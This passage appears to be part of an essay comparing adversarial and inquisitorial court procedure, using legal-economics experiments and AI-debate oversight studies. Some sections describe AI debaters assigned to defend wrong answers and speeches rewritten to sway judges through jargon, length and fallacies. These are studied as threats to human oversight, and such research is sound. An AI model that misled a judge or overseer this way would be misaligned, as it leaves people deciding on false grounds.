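The neutral students' behavior fits poorly with Dewatripont and Tirole's argument. These students lost points with every purchase and could not earn a bonus, yet they usually investigated as much as the partisans did. But a law student taking part in a single experiment may be more conscientious than an official working through many files.

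Partisan students passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, while neutral students passed on nearly the same mixture of facts they had found. The table shows how this affected the judge's picture of the case. The first number in each pair is the share of facts favoring the partisan's client or, where both students had the same role, the side with fewer facts.

| Who investigated | Facts they found | Facts the judge received |
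|---|---|---|
| Two neutral students | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutral students | 25–75 | 25–75 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |

The figure of 36 percent comes almost entirely from unequal effort. A partisan with a weak case bought 27.5 facts, of which about seven were favorable. A partisan with a strong case bought 17, of which about 13 were favorable. If each presented only the favorable ones, the weaker side would have seven of the 20 facts presented, or 35 percent. If both had bought the same number, the judge would have seen the true proportions even though each student withheld the unfavorable facts.

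When the facts were uneven, two partisans presented the judge with about 18 different facts between them, and two neutral students presented about 20, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not support the claim that partisan lawyers bring out more of the relevant facts.

It is less clear whether the extra help for the weaker side is a fault. Lind and colleagues point out that the additional search corrects the judge's impression if the first facts an investigator finds are unrepresentative, but makes the judge underestimate the stronger case if they are representative. The experiment could not show which happens more often, because the researchers set the proportions themselves and the case had no correct verdict. If early evidence usually favors the side that is in the right, the extra help will go mostly to people who are in the wrong. A criminal court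 might accept that to protect the occasional innocent defendant whose lawyer keeps looking when the evidence seems hopeless, though the same effect would help a prosecutor with a weak case.

The mixed pairs resemble a German criminal trial, in which the defense lawyer is a partisan and the prosecutor has a duty to be more neutral. With the mixed pairs, the judge's view always shifted toward the partisan's client, by 8 to 13 percentage points. If the aim is to favor defendants, this arrangement does so more consistently than having partisans on both sides.

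All of these students could afford to keep buying facts, unlike the underfunded defense lawyers Findley described. Demougin and Deffains compared the two procedures theoretically in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* and found that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But they concluded that inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls the whole investigation budget, while in an adversarial system each party's wealth limits how much it can investigate.

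### When only one side knows

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) ran an experiment in which one party, "Mr. Right," deserved to win and the other, "Mr. Wrong," knew a hidden fact that would discredit him. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the questioning and a referee listened and then decided. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the questioning and the parties were only witnesses.

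When the damaging information was private to Mr. Wrong, the inquisitorial version revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the information was correlated, meaning that Mr. Right had a clue about it, the adversarial version did better on both measures.

Suppose the driver was reading a text message when he hit the pedestrian. If the pedestrian noticed nothing, the driver's knowledge is private. The pedestrian's lawyer will concentrate on the signal and has no reason to ask about a phone, whereas a judge who routinely asks drivers what they were doing might find out about the text. If the pedestrian saw a glow on the driver's face, the information is correlated. His lawyer will immediately ask about the phone and demand the records, while a judge who doesn't know about the glow may never ask about it. The results probably reversed because a clue is most useful to someone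 who is allowed to ask the questions.

AI debates about a text hidden from the judge resemble the correlated case, but the honest debater has more than a clue, because both debaters can read the whole text. In the "Cool War" debate, for example, both could find the passage about the invoice. If only the dishonest debater had had access to that page, the judge would have been almost as badly off as the one who faced a dishonest consultant. The experiments therefore tested the value of an opponent under the most favorable conditions, and their results should not be extended to cases where only one party knows the decisive fact.

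Courts can partly create these favorable conditions. In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before the trial. In a criminal case, the prosecutor has to hand over important evidence that helps the defense. These rules let both sides see information that only one of them had, although a lawyer still has to know roughly what to ask for, and a prosecutor has to recognize what would help the defendant. So the experiment by Block and his co-authors, like the AI debates, is a better argument for the early disclosure that Findley wanted than for adversarial procedure in general.

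Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argued that adversarial procedure should be better at deciding disputes even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties together. The arbitrator can gain from the parties' conflict, for example by holding silence against whichever party was more likely to have evidence. Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, tested Shin's argument on the sessions in which nobody revealed the decisive fact, and found that the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. Adversarial referees were more inclined to divide the money equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model would predict. Equal division avoids the worst mistake, but Mr. Right always loses half of what he was owed.

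Common-law lawyers mainly use cross-examination to expose what a witness has left out. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, modeled its effect on parties who must pay to search for evidence and can then withhold some of it. They found that cross-examination by itself tends to make decisions worse.

To see why, suppose that 100 plaintiffs each present enough evidence to win, but 20 of them have hidden something that would defeat their claim. Without cross-examination, the court finds for all 100 and makes 20 mistakes. The defendants' lawyers want as many plaintiffs as possible to look dishonest, whether or not they are. Suppose their questions make 15 of the dishonest plaintiffs and 15 of the honest ones look dishonest. A plaintiff who looks dishonest is then as likely to be honest as not, so the court, which in this model resolves ties for the defendant,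 rejects all 30. It still makes 20 mistakes, because 15 honest plaintiffs lose and five dishonest ones win.

Cross-examination also discourages the search for evidence. Plaintiffs have less reason to look for evidence that may not survive questioning, and defendants can rely on attacking the plaintiff's evidence instead of finding their own. Fluet and Lanzi show that the court makes fewer mistakes with the same evidence if the witness's own lawyer can ask follow-up questions, since these restore the credibility of more honest witnesses than dishonest ones. Questions from the court judge can have the same effect. But the plaintiff still has less reason to search, so the overall effect could be positive or negative.

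### What the contest costs

Parties also spend money to make their evidence look better than it is. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models a case in which the plaintiff and the defendant both know the plaintiff's true loss, but the court knows only the average loss in such cases. Testifying has a fixed cost, and exaggerating costs extra, for example because an expert charges more the further the testimony is from the truth.

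Suppose the average loss is $50,000, testifying costs $10,000, and exaggerating by $10,000 costs another $5,000. If the true loss is between $40,000 and $60,000, testifying isn't worth the cost to either side, and the court awards the average. If the true loss is $80,000, the plaintiff testifies that it was about $89,500, at a total cost of about $14,500. The court expects the exaggeration, corrects for it and awards $80,000.

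Although the exaggeration deceives nobody, the plaintiff would lose money by stopping. An honest claim of $80,000 would save her about $4,500, but the court would assume she was exaggerating as usual and award her only about $71,000.

In the inquisitorial version, the court decides whether to hear neither party, one or both, and the parties must testify if called. Emons and Fluet found that this version is better if society cares very little or a great deal about accuracy, because the court can spend nothing or insist on the full story. Adversarial procedure can be better when accuracy is moderately important and testimony is expensive, because the parties come forward only when the true amount is far from the average. In a companion paper, *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, they found that each party exaggerates less when both testify than when one testifies alone.

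All of this assumes a court that knows exactly how much to subtract for exaggeration, which few juries could do. Some evidence suggests that competition can reduce the exaggeration itself. In a laboratory experiment reported in Boudreau and McCubbins's *Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making*, competition between two experts led them to make truthful statements and helped listeners make better decisions, contrary to the predictions of the standard theory of unverifiable claims.

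In another experiment, 234 students in Lausanne played doctors and patients in disputes over medical malpractice. The doctor first chose whether to pay for extra care, which cut the risk of harming the patient from 50 to 10 percent. If harm occurred, the patient sued for 100 units of an experimental currency, and each side decided how much to spend on the case. The bigger spender won, except that the side in the right had a head start, which represented the judge's own contribution to the evidence. It was worth 20 units in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one. Because the design assumed that a more active judge helps the side in the right, the experiment shows how people respond if that is true, but not whether inquisitorial procedure is more accurate.

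| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending per side, no chance to settle | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Average spending per side, after settlement talks failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Disputes settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Doctors who took care, no chance to settle | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Doctors who took care, settlement possible | 50.2% | 56.8% |

Students spent far more than the theory predicted, which was 40 units per side in the adversarial version and 15 per side in the inquisitorial one. In the adversarial version, the two sides together spent slightly more than the 100 units they were fighting over, and about 149 if they had tried and failed to settle. Some of that increase may have occurred because people who refuse to settle also tend to spend more.

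The higher cost of an adversarial trial also gave the parties more reason to settle, and they did so more often. Settling saves money, but it leaves fewer disputes for a fact-finder to decide. More doctors took care in the inquisitorial version, where a careful doctor had a better chance of winning in court. The difference in care was statistically significant only when settlement was impossible, and it was no longer reliable once the researchers allowed for how much the care had cost each doctor.

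## What would have to hold for the results to apply in court

The researchers in the Lausanne experiment always knew which side was in the right, and the AI debate researchers knew every correct answer, whereas a court hearing a real malpractice claim has to work out who is right. The AI debate researchers had to simplify to know the answers, and how useful their results are to lawyers depends on which simplifications matter.

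### Three readings of the experiments

On the most ambitious reading, the experiments support adversarial procedure because they isolate a general mechanism. If a well-informed opponent makes false claims harder to defend than true ones, this should apply to lawyers as much as to language models. The best argument for this view is the variety of the evidence. An opponent has helped judges when the advocates were students and when they were AI models, and on topics as different as science fiction, COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft. The link that Khan and colleagues found between persuasive debaters and accurate judges also held for AI judges whose preferences had not been used to select the arguments, so the debaters had not just learned the quirks of one judge.

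Some people interested in AI safety see trials and AI debates as closely related, though they have mostly applied ideas from law to AI debate. A newsletter summary of the forum post *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* calls evidence law a system "heavily optimized" for structuring debates. The post proposes training AI debaters to avoid kinds of argument that courts have learned to distrust, or having a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees them. One reader replied that the people who wrote the rules could have been wrong about which evidence misleads juries. This is a good objection because courts have rarely been able to check whether the rules are right about that.

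A more modest reading is that judges do better when they hear two opposing sides than when they hear one partisan alone. This leaves open how either arrangement compares with a neutral investigator. Michael and colleagues come closest to this position. They compare debate with litigation but call it an open question whether weighing two opposing accounts of the facts leads to the truth. Even this limited claim is useful in law, because courts sometimes hear only one side. A judge who decides whether to issue a search warrant normally hears only from the police, and an American grand jury hears mainly from the prosecutor.

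One could also argue that we can learn nothing about courts from the experiments, because a debate differs from a trial in too many ways at once. AI researchers themselves have made much of the case for this view. Michael and colleagues note that AI debate can avoid several faults that critics find in trials, since the same model can argue both sides and long debates cost little. But experiments on a procedure without those faults cannot show how much harm the faults do in court. Elasky and colleagues consider it only a hypothesis that their results for programs and puzzles will carry over to tasks such as evaluating a scientific proposal, which is a much smaller step than applying them to a murder trial.

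The differences between the experiments and a trial vary in how much they weaken the case for applying the results in court. Some would reduce the benefit of having an opponent, some would reduce the accuracy of any procedure, and a few make the experiments harder than a trial.

### Whether the evidence contains the answer

Michael and colleagues used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer. Khan and colleagues also required those readers to have rated the answer unambiguous. Both teams needed a correct answer to score the judges against. But removing the questions on which careful readers disagree is like removing the trials in which the evidence could support either verdict. Such cases may be especially common at trial, because parties who can predict the verdict have good reason to settle or plead guilty.

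Some doubtful questions got through anyway. Debaters in the 2023 experiment rated the official answer as completely arguable 10 percent of the time and more likely wrong than right another 3 percent. The researchers had told judges to pick the answer the question's writer had marked correct, so a judge facing an ambiguous question had to guess what the writer was thinking, which jurors don't have to do because a trial has no answer key.

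A hypothetical example shows how much this selection could matter. Khan's human judges were right 88 percent of the time after debates and 78 percent after consultancies. Suppose that only 40 of 100 trials have evidence as decisive as the stories provided, and that in the other 60 a fact-finder is right 55 percent of the time under either procedure. Overall accuracy would then be about 68 percent with an opponent and 64 percent without one, so the advantage would shrink from ten points to four. It might shrink less if cross-examination produced decisive evidence in some of the doubtful cases, which a debate about a fixed text cannot do.

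The decisive evidence in the stories was also short enough to quote. Michael and colleagues warn that some knowledge depends on complex patterns or many examples and may not be easy to explain in a few claims. A fraud trial, for example, can depend on a pattern across thousands of invoices, none of which proves fraud on its own.

### Debates about who did it

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a criminal trial. The experiment used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each described the scene, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without having the story to read.

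The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit common weaknesses in human judgment. Some versions were longer, some used more jargon, and others contained logical fallacies or tried to anchor the judge to facts from the opening. On average, the rewriting moved judges toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers rewrote the truthful side as often as the false one, so the technique helped whichever side used it. The four methods seemed to have similar effects, but none was statistically significant on its own.

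This result gives reason to doubt that an opponent will cancel out rhetoric, but the opponent in this experiment had no chance to respond to it. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and kept the other side's originals, including a rebuttal of the plainer version. In court, a defense lawyer who heard a prosecutor hide a weak argument behind jargon could point it out. The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if it had moved at least one of six AI models toward the rewritten side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric already shown to work on at least one model, much like a closing speech that a lawyer has tested on a focus group. The experiment didn't include a version with a single advocate, so it can't rule out that the same tricks would have worked even better without an opponent.

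The judges also had to blame one of the two suspects. In a real trial, the defense lawyer doesn't have to name another suspect, and the jury can acquit without knowing who did it.

### Evidence that may be false

Liu and colleagues told their debaters not to invent facts. In the story debates, software guaranteed that quotations were genuine, so a dishonest debater could choose misleading passages or misinterpret them but could not fabricate a quotation. A court has no comparable guarantee that witnesses are telling the truth.

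Suppose a witness to the traffic-light collision says the light was red, and such witnesses are right four times out of five. A jury that started with even odds should now put the probability of red at 80 percent. If the driver calls an equally reliable witness who says it was green, and the two witnesses' mistakes are independent, the probability returns to 50 percent and the jury knows no more than it did at the start. In the "Cool War" debate, by contrast, nobody could produce a version of the story in which the invoice did not exist.

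The adversarial process itself can make expert witnesses less reliable. Daniel Murrie, a psychologist whose research on bias among expert witnesses is covered in the Augusta Free Press article *Study*, said that most people in the field try to be objective but that the process sometimes distorts the truth. The debate experiments could not reproduce this effect, because the evidence was a short story, and hiring a debater does not change its text.

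Honest mistakes are also more common in court than in the experiments. Judges in the 2023 experiment usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to. This hurt the debater with the correct answer in two of the 24 debates that judges decided wrongly. In both, that debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. The debaters could reread the story before making a claim, while a pedestrian may have to describe a crossing from memory a year later. A lawyer cross-examining him will find errors in his account even if he is right about the light.

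Investigating officials also have to deal with unreliable witnesses, so this difference between the experiments and court is a stronger reason to distrust the experiments' accuracy figures than to reject their comparison between one advocate and two. The exception is where the contest itself makes witnesses less reliable.

### Who ends up accused

The experimenters made each side equally likely to have the correct answer. Prosecutors choose which cases to bring, and they presumably drop many in which the suspect looks innocent. Their choices affect how often convictions are wrong, even if trial procedure stays the same.

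The share of convictions that are wrong depends on how many defendants are guilty as well as on how accurate the trials are. Suppose a procedure is right 84 percent of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. If 50 of 100 defendants are guilty, it convicts 42 of them and eight innocent people, so 16 percent of the convictions are wrong. If 90 are guilty, it convicts about 76 of them and one or two innocent people, so about 2 percent of the convictions are wrong. A country may therefore have few wrongful convictions because its prosecutors charge mostly guilty people, and not because its trials are accurate.

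But 84 percent is probably too high for the innocent people who remain. A prosecutor looked at them and still thought they were guilty, so the evidence against them is likely to be unusually misleading. If the court acquitted only half of the ten innocent defendants in the second example, about 6 percent of its convictions would be wrong.

The experiments partly allow for this. Michael and colleagues paired the correct answer with the wrong answer that readers had most often picked as the most tempting, and Liu and colleagues chose their innocent suspects in a similar way. In this respect, the debates may resemble trials more than the even split suggests.

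### Two kinds of mistake

The story experiments counted every wrong answer equally, so a judge who misunderstood Pashkov's plan in one direction did no worse than a judge who misunderstood it in the other. Criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as a worse error than acquitting a guilty one. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

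The table compares four imaginary procedures for trying 100 defendants, of whom 50 are guilty. The last column counts one point for each guilty person acquitted and, following Blackstone, ten for each innocent person convicted.

| Procedure | Guilty acquitted | Innocent convicted | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 84% | 88 |
| B | 14 | 2 | 84% | 34 |
| C | 2 | 14 | 84% | 142 |
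| D | 20 | 2 | 78% | 40 |

Procedures A, B and C are equally accurate, but C convicts seven times as many innocent people as B. Procedure D is the least accurate, so an experiment that reported only accuracy would rank it last, but it is better than A by Blackstone's standard. In a comment under *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, its author accepts that proof beyond a reasonable doubt is in some sense contrary to truth-seeking, because it reflects a preference for punishing too little over too much.

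A fact-finder can apply this preference by convicting only when sure enough of guilt. Suppose a wrongful acquittal counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful conviction as 10. If *p* is the probability of guilt, acquitting has an expected harm of *p*, and convicting has an expected harm of 10(1 − *p*). Convicting is better only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. This rule works only if the fact-finder's confidence is accurate. Jurors as overconfident as the debate judges in New York would sometimes convict when the probability of guilt was below that threshold.

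Some AI experiments count the two kinds of mistake separately. When Elasky and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.5 proposed solutions to visual puzzles, it wrongly rejected correct solutions in 21.0 percent of cases. After it also read the proposer's defense of the solution, that figure fell to 2.5 percent, and its total error rate fell by 6.7 percentage points. But it accepted wrong solutions more often, in 27.7 percent of cases. If the proposer plays the part of a prosecutor, accepting a wrong solution corresponds to convicting an innocent person, so a court that heard more from the prosecution alone would make fewer mistakes overall but convict more innocent people. Adding a critic reduced wrongful acceptances to 18.5 percent.

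*VeRA* (2026) found a similar effect with 195 candidate answers to 58 problems. A single GPT-5.2 judge accepted an average of 24.7 wrong answers per run, while a debate system accepted 3.0. The debate system also rejected fewer correct answers, 21.0 compared with 27.7. It could use up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge used one, so extra checking probably explains some of the improvement.

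These results are encouraging for defense lawyers, but they depend on the burden of proof. In the programming part of their study, Elasky and colleagues instructed the judge to call a program wrong only if it had found a specific input on which the program failed. In a criminal trial, however, a defense lawyer can win by raising a reasonable doubt, without proving that the prosecution's account is false. No debate experiment with human judges has compared the two burdens, although one could easily do so by changing the instructions.

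### Courts made of language models

Several research groups have built simulated courts in which language models play the judge, lawyers and parties. These simulations look much more like trials than the debate experiments do, but they cannot show which procedure finds the truth, because the researchers do not score their outcomes against the truth.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, built a simulated criminal court called SimCourt, with a prosecutor, a defense attorney, a defendant, a judge and a stenographer. They ran 200 real cases through it and compared the results with the sentences the courts had imposed. With the simulated trial, the model correctly predicted whether the court had granted probation 73.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.5 percent without it. The trial hardly changed how often the prison term fell in the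 right legal range (88.0 percent compared with 87.0 percent). Legal experts also compared the simulated judges and lawyers with real ones on 30 aspects of their conduct, and in many situations they preferred the simulation.

None of these measures depends on whether the defendant was guilty, so a simulation could score well by repeating a legal system's mistakes. If the real court sent an innocent man to prison for three years, a simulated court would get full marks for imposing the same sentence and would be marked wrong for acquitting him.

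In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model scored simulated judgments in 100 cases by comparing them with the real ones. With Kimi-K2.5 as the judge, the staged trial raised the average score only from 5.11 to 5.19, and with two other models the gain was about a third of a point. The simulated judge also received facts that the real court had established. The trial could help the judge organize those facts and divide liability, but the judge did not have to find out what had happened.

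Other projects score how well the models behave. *Ready Jurist One* (2025) checks whether they complete each stage of the procedure, cite the right laws and reach a judgment similar to the reference judgment. *LegalWorld* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade qualities such as authenticity, role consistency and advocacy. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) studies how simulated jurors respond to emotional appeals in controversial criminal cases, and replaces testimony and cross-examination with a speech by the defendant. These are reasonable ways to build a training tool for law students, but following every rule in a trial doesn't guarantee that the right person is convicted.

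A better test of procedure would keep the evidence the same and change only who presents it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) takes this approach to checking factual claims, giving a single judge and a "Tribunal" of several roles the same packet of evidence and letting neither search for more. The single judge also decides each claim five times with the passages in a different order, which shows how much its verdict varies by chance. Researchers could do the same with a simulated court if they wrote the crime themselves, so that they knew who did it. They could give each simulated witness a partial and sometimes mistaken memory of the crime, then have either two partisan lawyers or one neutral official ask the questions. The results would still depend on how much the simulated witnesses resembled real people.

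### What people want besides accuracy

Even a perfect measure of accuracy would not settle which procedure a country should use. Courts protect some things, such as a client's confidential conversations with a lawyer, even when doing so keeps them from learning the truth. American juries can acquit a defendant even when the evidence shows guilt, if they think the case should never have been a criminal matter. In UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial*, one critic, Jain, doubts that AI jurors would think of doing this. An experiment with an answer key would count such an acquittal as a mistake, while Jain describes it as a democratic check on the government.

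Thibaut and Walker, two of the researchers behind the tavern-brawl experiment, proposed in 1978 that people associate inquisitorial procedure with the pursuit of truth and adversarial procedure with the pursuit of justice. Sevier (2014) tested this theory in two studies in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*. In the first, which covered both civil and criminal disputes, people thought adversarial procedure produced less truth but more justice than inquisitorial procedure. In the second, winning or losing strongly affected how much truth and justice litigants saw in adversarial procedure, but made no difference to their view of inquisitorial procedure.

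These are opinions about truth, and they don't show which procedure finds more of it. They still matter because every contested case has a loser, and a court needs losers to accept its decisions. If Sevier's result holds outside the laboratory, adversarial trials have the most trouble convincing the losers.

Latour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, tried to find out which part of adversarial procedure people like. The experiment put 99 male students on trial who believed they were innocent, while 124 other people watched. There were four procedures:

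- a single investigator
- two investigators
- two opposing attorneys, with the defendant's attorney assigned to him
- two opposing attorneys, with the defendant choosing his own

Compared with having a single investigator, defendants were significantly more satisfied only when they had all three elements of the adversarial model: a second attorney, an attorney on their own side, and a choice of attorney. The same was true of their satisfaction with guilty verdicts. For the people watching, only the number of attorneys made a significant difference. Both groups seemed to care whether there was enough opportunity to present evidence.

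The students were not facing prison, and satisfaction is not quite the same as the sense of justice that Sevier studied. But many poor defendants in the United States get a lawyer they did not choose, and Latour's defendants were not significantly more satisfied with such a lawyer than with a single investigator. If the chance to present evidence matters most, an inquisitorial court could also offer more of it, for example by letting each party nominate witnesses and question them after the judge has finished.
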